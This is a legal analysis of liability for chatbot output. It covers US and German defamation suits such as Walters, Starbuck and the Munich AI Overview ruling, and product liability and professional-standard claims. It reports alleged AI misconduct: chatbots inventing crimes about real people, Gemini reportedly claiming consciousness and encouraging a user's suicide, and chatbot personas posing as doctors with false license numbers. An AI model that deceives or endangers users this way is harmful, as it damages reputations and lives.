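### Public and private figures

Before 1964, a publisher in most American states could be liable for a false statement even if it had taken care. *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* ended that for public officials, who must now prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. The U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that some error is inevitable in free debate and that speakers need room for it. The Court extended the rule to public figures in 1967. A year later, *St. Amant v. Thompson* held that speakers are reckless only if they actually had serious doubts about the truth, so failing to investigate is not enough. The test therefore depends on what somebody thought, which makes it hard to apply when a chatbot produces a statement that no person thought about.

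*Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974) set a different rule for private people. Elmer Gertz, a Chicago lawyer, represented the family of a young man whom a policeman had killed. A magazine of the John Birch Society, an anti-communist group, falsely called Gertz a "Communist-fronter" and implied that he had a criminal record. The Court held that states could let private claimants recover without proving actual malice, but had to require some fault. It reasoned that private people have less access to the media to answer a falsehood and have not sought public attention. But a claimant like Gertz must still prove actual malice to win punitive damages or presumed damages, which a jury awards without proof of loss.

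In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), the Court relaxed the actual malice requirement for presumed and punitive damages when the false statement involves a purely private matter. A credit agency had falsely told five subscribers that a building contractor was bankrupt, and the Court let the contractor keep both kinds of damages without proof of actual malice.

| Claimant and subject | Fault required for proven harm | Fault required for presumed or punitive damages |
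|---|---|---|
| Public official or public figure | Actual malice | Actual malice |
| Private person, matter of public concern | At least negligence | Actual malice |
| Private person, private matter | Set by state law, usually negligence | Set by state law |

A chatbot that tells a landlord an applicant was once evicted may resemble the credit agency more than the *New York Times*. But most of the well-known chatbot suits come from people with an audience, who face the hardest standard. That standard is unlikely to change soon. In mid-2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal by the lawyer Alan Dershowitz in his suit against CNN. Techdirt described the appeal as an attempt to overturn *Sullivan*.

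### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Fred Riehl, a journalist and board member of a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit the group had brought. It responded that it could not open the link he gave it, but after more questions it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling the group's money. The real suit did not accuse Walters of anything. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the claim was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI over the summary.

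The suit survived a motion to dismiss in January 2024. The Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint* is one paragraph long and gives no reasons. Both sides then gathered evidence, and on May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment.

Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the reply as a statement of fact. Riehl had seen OpenAI's general disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things. He had also received a more specific warning from ChatGPT that it had no information about the period when the complaint was filed, as AEI notes. Riehl admitted that he had not believed the accusation, and Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) presents this admission and the disclaimers as the core of the decision.

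Walters also lost on fault. He argued that it was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing that it would sometimes generate falsehoods. Cason answered that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI would be liable for every error however much care it took. Walters also offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to prevent such errors were industry-leading, and Walters presented no expert to dispute it. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) had described Walters as a nationally known public figure. Cason agreed, so Walters also had to prove actual malice.

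Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual loss. He could not get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

Each of these failures was enough to defeat the claim, so the decision is a poor guide to a case with only one of them. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thought Walters should have dropped the suit once he admitted that he had suffered no losses. Goldman also saw a problem with measuring OpenAI's care against industry practice, since a company of its size essentially sets that practice and will nearly always meet it.

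### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, complained to Google long before he sued it. In December 2023 he posted on X that Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, was linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck's complaint says that Google's legal department received letters from him on July 31 and August 12, 2025. He then sued over 22 outputs dated between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They included false claims that women had accused him of sexual assault, that he had a criminal record and that he had taken part in the riot at the U.S. Capitol. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

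A Google spokesperson said the issues mostly concerned Bard errors that the company had addressed in 2023, according to PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit*. The dates of the 22 outputs do not fit that explanation.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Her decision is of limited use to other claimants for two reasons. First, Google had assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, so she did not decide that question. Second, a Delaware judge must let a case continue if recovery is "reasonably conceivable", whereas federal courts require a claim to be plausible, a standard between possible and probable. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with Eugene Volokh, calls Delaware's pleading rules unusually permissive.

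**Publication.** Google objected that Starbuck had not said who received the outputs. His complaint mentioned his children and colleagues, and two unnamed people who had asked him in person about Google's claims. It also alleged that Google's AI had "admitted" giving false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google questioned why the judge should believe this figure when Starbuck himself described the software as a habitual liar. Judge Adams replied that the software might track its users and the count might be correct, so she could infer that some of those users had seen the outputs in the suit.

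The number is almost useless as evidence unless Google gave the model access to usage records, because a language model can generate a made-up count of the people it has misled as easily as a made-up criminal conviction. But Google's logs may show how many people asked about Starbuck, and the ruling gives him a chance to see them.

**Actual malice.** For the motion, both sides accepted that Starbuck is a public figure. As in *Sullivan*, he will have to trace actual malice to the people responsible for the publication. He relied on another alleged admission by the chatbot, that Google had deliberately engineered the software to damage people its executives disagree with. Adams called the theory "sensational" but would not reject it before any evidence was available. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) singles out this attempt to prove a company's malice from its chatbot's words.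 The admission has the same weakness as the user count, because a leading question can produce it. Starbuck will need emails, test results or testimony from people at Google.

The letters to the legal department are more promising. Judge Adams had not seen them, so she did not know which statements they identified. She thought they might have listed the same accusations and reached people who could have fixed the problem but did nothing. Google argued that lawyers are not responsible for the software's output. Adams was not convinced, because managing such a tool is a team effort and there is hardly any case law on the point. Still, the letters may not cover every statement. The last output, on October 17, contained the claim that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg. If the software had never generated that claim before, a letter from August could not have warned anyone about it.

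**Damages.** Google argued that Tennessee law applied because Starbuck lives there. Tennessee does not allow presumed damages for defamation, and Google said he had not explained how his reputation had suffered. Adams found that she did not have to choose between Tennessee and Delaware law. Under Delaware law, Starbuck could rely on defamation per se. Tennessee's highest court has accepted emotional distress as sufficient injury, and Starbuck described fears that someone would attack his family over the accusations. He said that the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another political commentator, had worsened those fears, and that police had arrested a person for threatening to kill him.

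The two rulings do not really conflict, because Walters's suit also survived a motion to dismiss before failing 16 months later for lack of evidence. Starbuck could still lose in the same way.

### When the software mixes up two people

Starbuck says that Google's software invented both the accusations against him and their sources. In other cases, it seems to have attached true facts to the wrong person, an error that is easier to trace and probably easier to prevent.

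Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above the search results, included a claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had in fact sued several solar lenders. The company says customers who saw the summary cancelled their contracts, and it seeks more than $100 million in damages. Google moved the case to federal court, but it returned to state court in January 2026, and there is no reported ruling on whether the overview was defamatory.

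If the allegations are true, Wolf River, unlike Walters, can point to readers who believed the statement and a loss it can quantify. Its main difficulty may be proving fault. A business that is not a public figure ordinarily needs to prove only negligence, but Minnesota's highest court held in *Jadwin v. Minneapolis Star & Tribune* (1985) that companies suing the media over matters of legitimate public interest must prove actual malice. The parties could therefore dispute whether a search engine that writes summaries is part of the media.

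Jeffery Battle, a veteran who runs an aerospace education business, sued Microsoft in 2023. Its Bing search engine had combined his biography with that of Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. In October 2024 a federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to private arbitration, so the case set no precedent. Companies can rely on arbitration clauses only against people who accepted their terms, and many people defamed by chatbots never did.

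The suit by James Keene, whose work for the FBI inspired the television series *Black Bird*, has gone further. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google said he was serving a life sentence, citing a Wikipedia article that did not contain the claim. The life sentence matches that of Larry Hall, the prisoner whose confidence Keene was sent to win. In September 2026 a federal judge in Chicago let part of the suit proceed. That ruling is somewhat more encouraging for claimants than the Delaware one, because the federal pleading standard is stricter. In an amended complaint filed on October 14, Keene alleges that Google kept repeating false claims about him until late September 2026, long after he had told the company they were wrong.

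### Whose statement is an AI Overview?

A Munich court ruled on the question that Google had conceded for the sake of argument in Delaware. Two related publishing companies found that a search for one of their names and the German word for "scam" produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and said they were known for dubious business practices and lured customers into subscription traps. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". On February 2, 2026, the publishers' lawyers emailed Google a complaint. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that address and referred them to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still produced a similar text.

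On May 28, the regional court LG München I (2026) granted most of the preliminary injunction the publishers wanted, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had argued that it merely displayed information from other people's websites. Under German law, a search engine that does this doesn't have to act until it receives specific notice of an obvious violation. The court had to decide whether an overview was such a search result or Google's own statement.

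The judges held that the overview's text was Google's own. The overview answered the question in its own words, under its own headings, and advised readers. More importantly, it contained claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. The first source listed was a law firm's warning about other businesses, and it did not mention the publishers. The judges attributed the text to Google because Google had introduced the software, offered it to users and alone could influence how it worked.

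They also explained why Google did not need the protection that ordinary search has. A search engine cannot contact the writer of every page it lists, but Google could compare an overview with the pages it was based on. People can also search the internet without overviews. Treating the overview as someone else's statement would have left the publishers with nobody to sue, since the accusation did not appear on any of the linked pages.

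Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, finds the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The Munich judges based liability on who supplied and controlled the system. This avoids the problem faced by the judge in *Garcia*, who could not find anyone who had chosen the words. For the Munich judges, the absence of a human author affected only how much protection the words deserved. They wrote that an opinion generated by an algorithm does not express a conviction anyone has reached, so Google's interest was mainly commercial.

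The ruling awards no damages, so it is less threatening to Google than it may sound. Under section 1004 of the German Civil Code, a court can order someone to stop an unlawful interference without finding fault, while damages under section 823 require at least negligence. American courts rarely forbid a statement before trial, since the First Amendment weighs heavily against it. German law also required Google to show that the most damaging factual claims were true. In the United States, the claimant normally has to prove that such claims are false, at least on matters of public concern.

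The publishers won only in part. They failed to stop the claim that they worked with a particular debt collector, because such a claim is not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof and they had offered no evidence against it.

Google is contesting the decision (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). It told Xpert.Digital that the case concerned "specific and narrowly defined errors" and that it planned to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026). No appeal ruling appears to have been issued by early December 2026. Appeals in preliminary proceedings can go no further than the higher regional court, so Germany's Federal Court of Justice could settle the question only in a full lawsuit.

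### Does a disclaimer defeat belief?

Google has made much the same argument in the United States and Germany. According to the legal news service Mealey's, in *Google* (2026), the company told the federal court in Illinois in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews convey facts, because disclaimers accompany them. In Munich, its lawyers said that people know they can't blindly trust AI-generated information and can check the links.

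The Munich judges were not persuaded, because an overview is complete in itself and this one contained no hint that it might be unreliable. They compared it to a newspaper's front page, where a false headline can be unlawful even if the article inside corrects it. They added that the overview would lose much of its usefulness if everyone knew they had to check every link.

That last point is a good answer to the broadest version of the defense, because a company can't easily advertise a product as a source of answers and then tell a court that no sensible person believes them. Walters raised a similar objection in Georgia. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) quotes him comparing OpenAI to a neighborhood gossip who begins every story by saying it may not be true. A human gossip generally can't escape liability that way. Goldman noted that if OpenAI's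 disclaimers are enough, they would end this whole category of lawsuit.

*Walters* does not have to mean that a standard disclaimer is enough to defeat a defamation claim. Riehl knew far more than a standard notice would have told him. ChatGPT had said it couldn't open the document it then claimed to summarize, and Riehl was on the board of the group involved and could get the real complaint. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" doesn't identify which sentence is wrong, so someone choosing between two electricians may read a false statement about one and simply hire the other.

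The Delaware ruling is more favorable to claimants on this point. Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers because nothing before her showed what they said or who had seen them. She also held that under Delaware law a claimant need not prove that any reader believed the statement, only that a reader would understand it as defamatory. That seems the better rule, because a court can still consider skepticism and disclaimers without holding that nobody could believe a chatbot. If a reader was skeptical, the harm is small or nonexistent, and the court can account for that when it assesses damages. The disclaimer may also help the company on fault, as evidence that it tried to prevent misunderstanding.

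### Is an output that one user sees published?

A statement counts as published in defamation law if it reaches at least one person other than the claimant. Riehl was the only known reader in *Walters*, but Walters lost for other reasons. If only the claimant saw the output, there is no publication. If the claimant arranged for a friend to request the statement, courts often find that the claimant consented to it. People who worry about what chatbots tell others tend to test the chatbots themselves, so the screenshots in a complaint may not show that anyone else saw the statement.

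Adams thought Google was asking too much of Starbuck. She cited a rule under which courts presume that someone has read an article in a circulating newspaper. The comparison is imperfect because every copy of a newspaper contains the same article, whereas a chatbot generates a new reply each time, so a false statement shown to Starbuck may never have been shown to anyone else.

A claimant who cannot find anyone who read the false accusation could use statistics to prove publication. Suppose an expert asks the chatbot a natural question about the claimant 1,000 times and the accusation appears in 30 replies, or 3%. If *n* other people have asked the same question, the chance that at least one of them saw the accusation is 1 − 0.97^*n*. This passes 50% when *n* is 23 and reaches about 95% when *n* is 100. The claimant could therefore meet the usual civil standard of proof if the company's logs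 record a few dozen people asking the question. The calculation assumes that the model and the wording stayed the same, but companies often change their models. It also cannot identify a particular reader, such as an employer who refused the claimant a job.

The effect on a single reader would matter more under English law. A claimant does not generally have to prove that the publisher was at fault. Since the Defamation Act 2013, however, a statement is defamatory only if it has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. For a business, that harm must include serious financial loss. A false statement read only by a skeptical journalist would not meet this test, but one that led a bank to refuse the claimant a loan might.

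### Does notice create knowledge?

Before a complaint arrives, nobody at a chatbot company is likely to have considered whether a particular statement is false, so actual malice is very hard to prove. *Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) argues that if someone tells a company that its software is generating a particular falsehood, and the company does not take reasonable steps to block it, later repetitions are made with knowledge that the statement is false. Under this approach, which Volokh calls "notice-and-blocking", even public figures could sue, but a company would not be liable to them for errors it had never heard about. Private claimants could also argue that the company had designed the software carelessly, without having given notice.

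Liability for failing to remove someone else's defamatory statement has precedents outside computing. In *Hellar v. Bianco* (1952), a defamatory message about a woman appeared on the wall of a tavern's men's room. A California appeals court held that the tavern owner, who had not written the message but controlled the wall, could be liable if the owner had been told of the message and left it there too long.

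A complaint does not necessarily show that a publisher knew or suspected a statement was false. In *Sullivan*, the *New York Times* refused Sullivan's request to retract the advertisement. The Supreme Court did not treat the refusal as evidence of actual malice, partly because the paper had reasonably doubted that the advertisement referred to him and had asked him to explain. Google also asked the Munich publishers for more information, three weeks after their first complaint. American courts have held that a denial alone does not show that a journalist doubted the story, because people usually deny accusations against them.

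Notice counts for more against a chatbot company than against a newspaper, for two reasons. First, a newspaper has usually printed the story by the time the denial arrives, but a chatbot produces a new statement with every reply, so the complaint can come before the publication. This is why the dates in Starbuck's suit matter so much. Second, a reporter who receives a denial can weigh it against interviews and documents. If a company looks for the basis of a chatbot's accusation and finds none, it has no reason to believe the chatbot's version over the denial.

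A doctor's case in Germany shows how little investigation may be needed. According to *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026), Google's AI Mode attributed another professor's criminal conviction to the doctor, who wrote to Google on August 28, 2026, the day he learned of the error. Google refused to act, even after a lawyer's letter in September. The regional court in Aachen then issued a preliminary injunction against the answers. The Munich judges suggested that a duty to check an overview might arise only after notice, but they refused to limit that duty to obvious violations, since Google could compare the overview with its sources.

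Blocking a false AI-generated claim is harder than removing a web page because there is no stored sentence to delete. If a company blocks one wording, the accusation may return in another, and retraining a model for each complaint would be slow. After the publishers complained, Google's overview changed and even included a warning not to confuse them with the dubious business. The judges still granted the injunction because Google could not rule out that the old claims would return. Under Volokh's approach, this uncertainty would not make Google liable if it had taken reasonable steps that failed.

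The crudest remedy is to stop a chatbot from discussing someone at all. Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 after ChatGPT said that he had gone to prison for bribery, when he had actually helped expose it. By late 2024, users had noticed that ChatGPT broke off its replies when it reached certain names, including his. This prevented the falsehood, but it also stopped ChatGPT from telling anyone that he had helped expose the bribery, and it affected everyone else called Brian Hood.

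People could also use the system to hide the truth. A politician with a real criminal conviction could send a letter like Starbuck's, and a company that earns nothing from answering questions about that politician would be tempted to comply. The appeals court in *Zeran v. America Online* gave a similar reason in 1997 for refusing to make online services liable after notice. A company can reduce the problem by asking for evidence and checking the chatbot's claim against published sources. It would still have to judge some disputes where the sources conflict, and a rule that punished only failures to block would encourage it to block the claim in those cases.

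Notice also depends on the victim finding out about the false statement. Starbuck has a large following, and strangers told him what Google's software was generating about him. If a recruiter asks a chatbot about a job applicant and then rejects them without explanation, the applicant may never learn what the chatbot generated.

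## What standard of fault suits words that no person chose?

Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) uses a 1983 Georgia case to show that courts have dealt with accidental words before. A telephone directory had printed a car repair shop's slogan, "Get it in gear", as "Get it in rear". Presumably nobody at the phone company chose that wording, but a state appeals court treated the misprint as libel.

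Most legal thresholds for verbal harm depend on what a speaker knew or wanted. Incitement requires intent, threats require recklessness, and fraud requires knowledge that a statement is false. These standards are hard to apply to a chatbot, whose replies nobody can proofread in advance as a publisher can proofread a page. If courts require those mental states and find none, a company may escape liability for a reply that would have been actionable coming from a person. If they drop the requirement, they need another test, and scholars have proposed several that would often lead to different outcomes in the same case.

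### What the employees knew

The most conservative answer is to keep the existing rules and look for a responsible person at the company. This reserves the most serious findings for people who did something seriously wrong and preserves the protection for honest mistakes that *New York Times v. Sullivan* gave speakers.

Sometimes there may be evidence of what people at the company knew. In April 2026, families filed seven complaints against OpenAI over a school shooting in British Columbia, in which a ChatGPT user allegedly killed eight people. According to Law360's *Mealey's Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the families allege that employees warned months before the attack that the user posed a real threat, and that the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, took no action. The families plead negligence and product liability, but if the allegation is true, a jury could also consider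 what particular people knew about the user.

The main objection is that this standard rewards ignorance. Henderson and colleagues warn that companies may avoid finding out what their models generate. A company that finds dangerous answers in tests and retrains the model creates a record of what its staff knew, and it could avoid creating that record by never testing.

Willful blindness is a partial remedy. Courts can treat someone as knowing a fact if that person believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. But in copyright cases, courts have generally required awareness of specific infringements, not just of infringement by users in general. By the same reasoning, knowing that a chatbot sometimes invents crimes, as everyone in the industry does, would not amount to knowing that it will invent one about Mark Walters.

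### Careful design instead of a guilty mind

Henderson and colleagues would drop the state-of-mind requirement for defamation by AI. A company would be liable only if it had failed to use standard practices for reducing the risk of false statements. They also propose a safe harbor to protect companies that follow recognized best practices. These might include keeping purely generative tools out of a search engine when it claims to report what is on the internet, and limiting or labeling answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine.

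Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reach a similar position in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They compare an AI system to an agent who acts for someone else but has no intentions. The law often judges people without examining their thoughts, either by comparing their conduct with a reasonable person's or by treating them as if they intended the foreseeable results. Ayres and Balkin would judge the people and companies behind an AI system in the same ways. Otherwise, a company could reduce its duty of care by replacing an employee with software, such as a chatbot that answers an airline's customers' questions about fares.

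Their case for a reasonableness standard is stronger than their case for attributing intentions. In *Rhodes*, the UK Supreme Court abolished a rule that attributed intention to defendants as a matter of law. If a jury had to treat a foreseeable suicide as intended, it would be condemning a company that was only careless for something much worse.

In defamation cases, judges can't simply drop the actual malice requirement for public figures, because it comes from the First Amendment. The judge in Starbuck's suit against Google applied it. Henderson and colleagues, however, think the constitutional limits on defamation seem less applicable to AI, which has no state of mind.

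Under the safe harbor, someone must decide what counts as standard practice, and Dickinson warns that large technology companies tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Negligence law already limits an industry's power to set its own standard. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners responsible, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new equipment. Under that rule, following industry practice is evidence of care but does not prove it. A safe harbor would make it proof, which would give companies more certainty but prevent courts from finding a whole industry careless.

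### A duty that depends on the relationship

A standard of reasonable care helps a claimant only if the company owed them a duty. *Negligent AI Speech* (2023), by the law professor Jane Bambauer, focuses on this duty. Bambauer explains that publishers of dangerous misinformation have usually won because nobody has a general duty to strangers to publish accurate information. Duties of that kind come from narrower relationships, such as that between doctor and patient.

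Under this approach, a court would consider which relationship a chatbot most resembles. A chatbot that answers trivia questions is close to an encyclopedia, while an app that sells regular counseling sessions is closer to a clinic. An advantage is that this leaves authors and general reference works alone.

However, a general-purpose chatbot can be both within one conversation. Adam Raine allegedly started with geometry homework, and a judge would have to decide at which message a duty began. The company also controls how the relationship looks, and could disclaim any duty in its terms of use while designing the chatbot to win the user's trust.

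Courts could instead limit the duty to certain kinds of danger. In *Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District* (1997), school officials had written glowing recommendations for an administrator without mentioning accusations of sexual misconduct against him. Another school hired him, and he allegedly assaulted a student there. The officials had no relationship with the student, but California's highest court let her sue for negligent misrepresentation because their misleading letters had created a foreseeable risk of physical injury. A similar rule for chatbots would cover a false assurance that two medicines are safe together but not a bleak opinion about life, so it would do little for the family of Mathias Habib.

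### Are a chatbot's answers a product?

In *Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), the law professor Nina Brown proposes using product liability for defamation by chatbots. A court would then ask whether the company could have designed a safer chatbot, not what anyone believed about a particular sentence. The strongest objection is that product law developed to compensate people for bodily injuries and damaged property, not lost reputations. This objection doesn't apply to a suit over a death, but such a suit would have to overcome *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), which held that the information in a mushroom guide was not a product under product liability law.

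In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became critically ill and needed liver transplants after using *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. They sued Putnam, which had imported the book from a British publisher. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it. The judges feared that strict liability would make authors and publishers reluctant to share ideas. They also rejected the negligence claim because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of what it publishes.

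The judges accepted one exception from earlier cases, aeronautical charts, which pilots use much as they use a compass. They suggested that software might be another if it failed to produce the result it was designed for. A chatbot is hard to place because it supplies ideas, like the encyclopedia, but people also use it as a tool for particular tasks. OpenAI also built the system that generates ChatGPT's answers, whereas Putnam neither wrote nor edited the encyclopedia.

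Google relied on a similar distinction in *Gavalas v. Google LLC*, a federal suit that Joel Gavalas filed in San Jose in March 2026 over the suicide of his 36-year-old son, Jonathan. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* reports that it appeared to be the first wrongful-death suit over Gemini, Google's chatbot. The complaint alleges that Gemini claimed to be conscious, formed a romantic bond with Jonathan, drew him into violent delusions and then encouraged his suicide. Google responded that Gemini had told him it was an AI and had repeatedly referred him to crisis hotlines, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*.

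On May 15, 2026, Google asked the court to dismiss the suit. It argued that the "dynamic outputs" of chatbots are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). The judge appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December.

Variation in a model's replies is a weak reason to dismiss the claim, because the model's trained weights, standing instructions and safety filters stay the same until the company changes them. A loaded die also gives varying results, but a few thousand throws can show that it is loaded, even though a single throw can't.

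Google's argument is stronger when the alleged defect is an idea. A jury could not call a reply about consciousness after death defective without judging what it said, and the court in *Winter* meant to prevent that. Gavalas will have a stronger case on defects that a jury can assess without judging the chatbot's ideas. For example, he alleges that Google's systems flagged his son's account 38 times over self-harm and violence and that nobody intervened. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway similarly distinguished defects in the app from ideas within it.

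### Two tests for a design defect

Under the **consumer expectations** test, a design is defective if the product, used in a foreseeable way, is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. California's highest court limited this test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994) to cases where jurors can rely on everyday experience. Drivers expect a car not to explode at a stoplight, for example, but have no particular expectation about how its frame should bend in a complicated crash.

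Parents would probably expect a chatbot not to help a child plan a suicide, but few users have any expectation about how well its safeguards should work after several months of conversation. The more often people hear that chatbots invent facts, the less accuracy they expect, so under the test a company could benefit from having a well-known defect.

The **risk-utility** test asks whether a design's dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the injury was, whether a safer design was feasible, how much it would have cost, and whether it would have made the product less useful. California puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, but many other states make the claimant identify a reasonable alternative design. Dickinson observes that this has moved "strict" product liability toward negligence.

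National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) points out that nobody can trace a particular reply from a language model to a particular piece of programming, so developers may argue that neither side can apply the test. A similar difficulty arose when drivers alleged that their Toyotas had accelerated by themselves. The drivers' expert could not identify the precise software bug, but a federal judge let the litigation proceed in 2013.

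A claimant could compare two versions of a chatbot without explaining how either one works. Suppose the version on sale gives a dangerous answer 4 times in 1,000 and a feasible alternative does so once. Three of every four dangerous answers would then be due to the worse design, so there is a 75% chance that the alternative would not have given this claimant the dangerous answer, which satisfies the usual civil standard of proof. If the alternative gave 3 dangerous answers in 1,000, the chance would be only 25%, and the claimant would need other evidence that the design caused the answer. In both cases the claimant must still prove that the answer caused the injury.

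### The social media trials

Social media companies also argued that they provide services, not products. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) treats *Garcia* as an extension of the reasoning that federal courts used to reject that argument. In California state court, by contrast, the judge overseeing the social media cases dismissed the product liability claims in 2023 but let users continue to sue for negligence.

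The first of those cases went to trial in Los Angeles in early 2026. Snap and TikTok settled beforehand on undisclosed terms. The plaintiff, a young woman, blamed features such as endless scrolling and automatic playback for her compulsive use and poor mental health. In March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it punitive damages. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million in civil penalties under the state's consumer protection law.

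The Los Angeles verdict doesn't bind other courts, and the settlements may show only that Snap and TikTok wanted to avoid a trial. But the woman won without proving that Instagram or YouTube was a product. If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, the Raines could still try to win the same way.

But the comparison has a limit. The judge in Los Angeles told jurors not to consider the content of the posts and videos the woman had seen. Other users had made most of that content, so the jurors could set it aside and still assess the scrolling. A chatbot's design generates the content, so telling jurors to ignore what ChatGPT told Adam Raine would remove most of the evidence.

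### Liability without fault

Under strict liability, claimants would not have to prove that anyone was at fault. This makes most sense when an accident is obvious but its cause is hard to identify. One of Dickinson's examples is a self-driving car that swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. Everyone can see the collision, but experts may never agree whether the code, the training data or some interaction between systems caused it. Dickinson notes that some scholars recommend strict liability for autonomous machines of this kind.

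When words cause harm, it is harder to say what the accident was. An accurate answer about a medicine can contribute to a death, but hardly anyone would make a company pay for every such answer. A strict liability rule would therefore need to define a bad answer. If a bad answer is one that a reasonable company would have prevented, the claimant would still have to prove negligence.

American law holds manufacturers liable without fault for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, such as a bottle with a cracked neck. A court would probably treat Yuanbao's insults as a design problem instead, because they did not come from a faulty copy of the model. Every copy contains the same trained numbers. A claimant might still argue that the insults were a manufacturing defect because they departed from what Tencent intended.

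Henderson and colleagues oppose strict liability because it could shut down a promising industry. They also worry that companies would respond to broad liability by building models that say only pleasant things about people, or nothing at all. *Gertz* mostly rules out strict liability for defamation because it requires some fault.

One intermediate option is *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that would not ordinarily happen without it. In the classic case, from 1863, a barrel of flour fell from a dealer's window onto a pedestrian. The doctrine is a poor fit for ordinary chatbot errors, which happen even when companies are careful, but it would suit a case in which a homework app for young children sent them sexual messages.

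Mihailis Diamantis makes another proposal in *Reasonable AI* (2025). As Dickinson explains it, an AI system would count as reasonable if it caused less harm at a task than the weighted average for all the people and machines that do it. Suppose people cause 10 injuries per million tasks and AI systems average 4. If each group does half the work, the average is 7, and a system that causes 6 passes. Once AI does 90% of the work, the average falls to 4.6 and the same system fails. The standard thus becomes stricter as AI does more of the work, without anyone rewriting the rule. But it requires reliable figures for harm, which nobody has for conversations with suicidal people.

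### The standard of a licensed professional

Some claimants want chatbots that give medical advice to meet a doctor's standard. The parents of a 19-year-old student who died of an accidental overdose sued in California in May 2026. According to Law360, they allege that ChatGPT advised him to take a combination of drugs, and their claims include practicing medicine without a license. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a similar accusation by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive.

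In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State, acting as a regulator, asks a court to stop Character Technologies from practicing medicine unlawfully. Investigators found characters that claimed to be licensed professionals, including psychiatrists, and one gave an invalid Pennsylvania license number, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character AI Over Fake Medical Claim*. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors*, describes chatbots on five other sites that also gave a reporter false license numbers. The reporter asked for the numbers and sometimes had to write the description that turned the chatbot into a doctor. A user who wrote such a description might know it was a game, but someone who chose a ready-made "psychiatrist"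 might not.

New York's highest court held in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926) that breaking the licensing law did not by itself make an unlicensed chiropractor negligent, but that he was still held to the skill and care of a licensed practitioner. If courts applied that rule to chatbots, expert witnesses could compare the advice with what a competent clinician would have told the patient, and nobody would need to explain how the model worked.

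The rule fits best when a company sells its chatbot as a therapist or doctor. If it covered every health question, companies might stop their chatbots from answering them, and people who can't afford a doctor would lose the most. A doctor can also examine a patient and order tests, while a chatbot usually has only what the user types.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) affects how states can impose professional standards. Colorado had prohibited licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who uses only talk therapy, challenged the law. The Court ruled for her 8–1 and sent the case back to the lower courts. It held that the law discriminated by viewpoint when applied to talk therapy, because it let counselors support a client's gender transition but not try to change the client's gender identity.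 The Court also refused to treat professional speech as a separate category with weaker protection.

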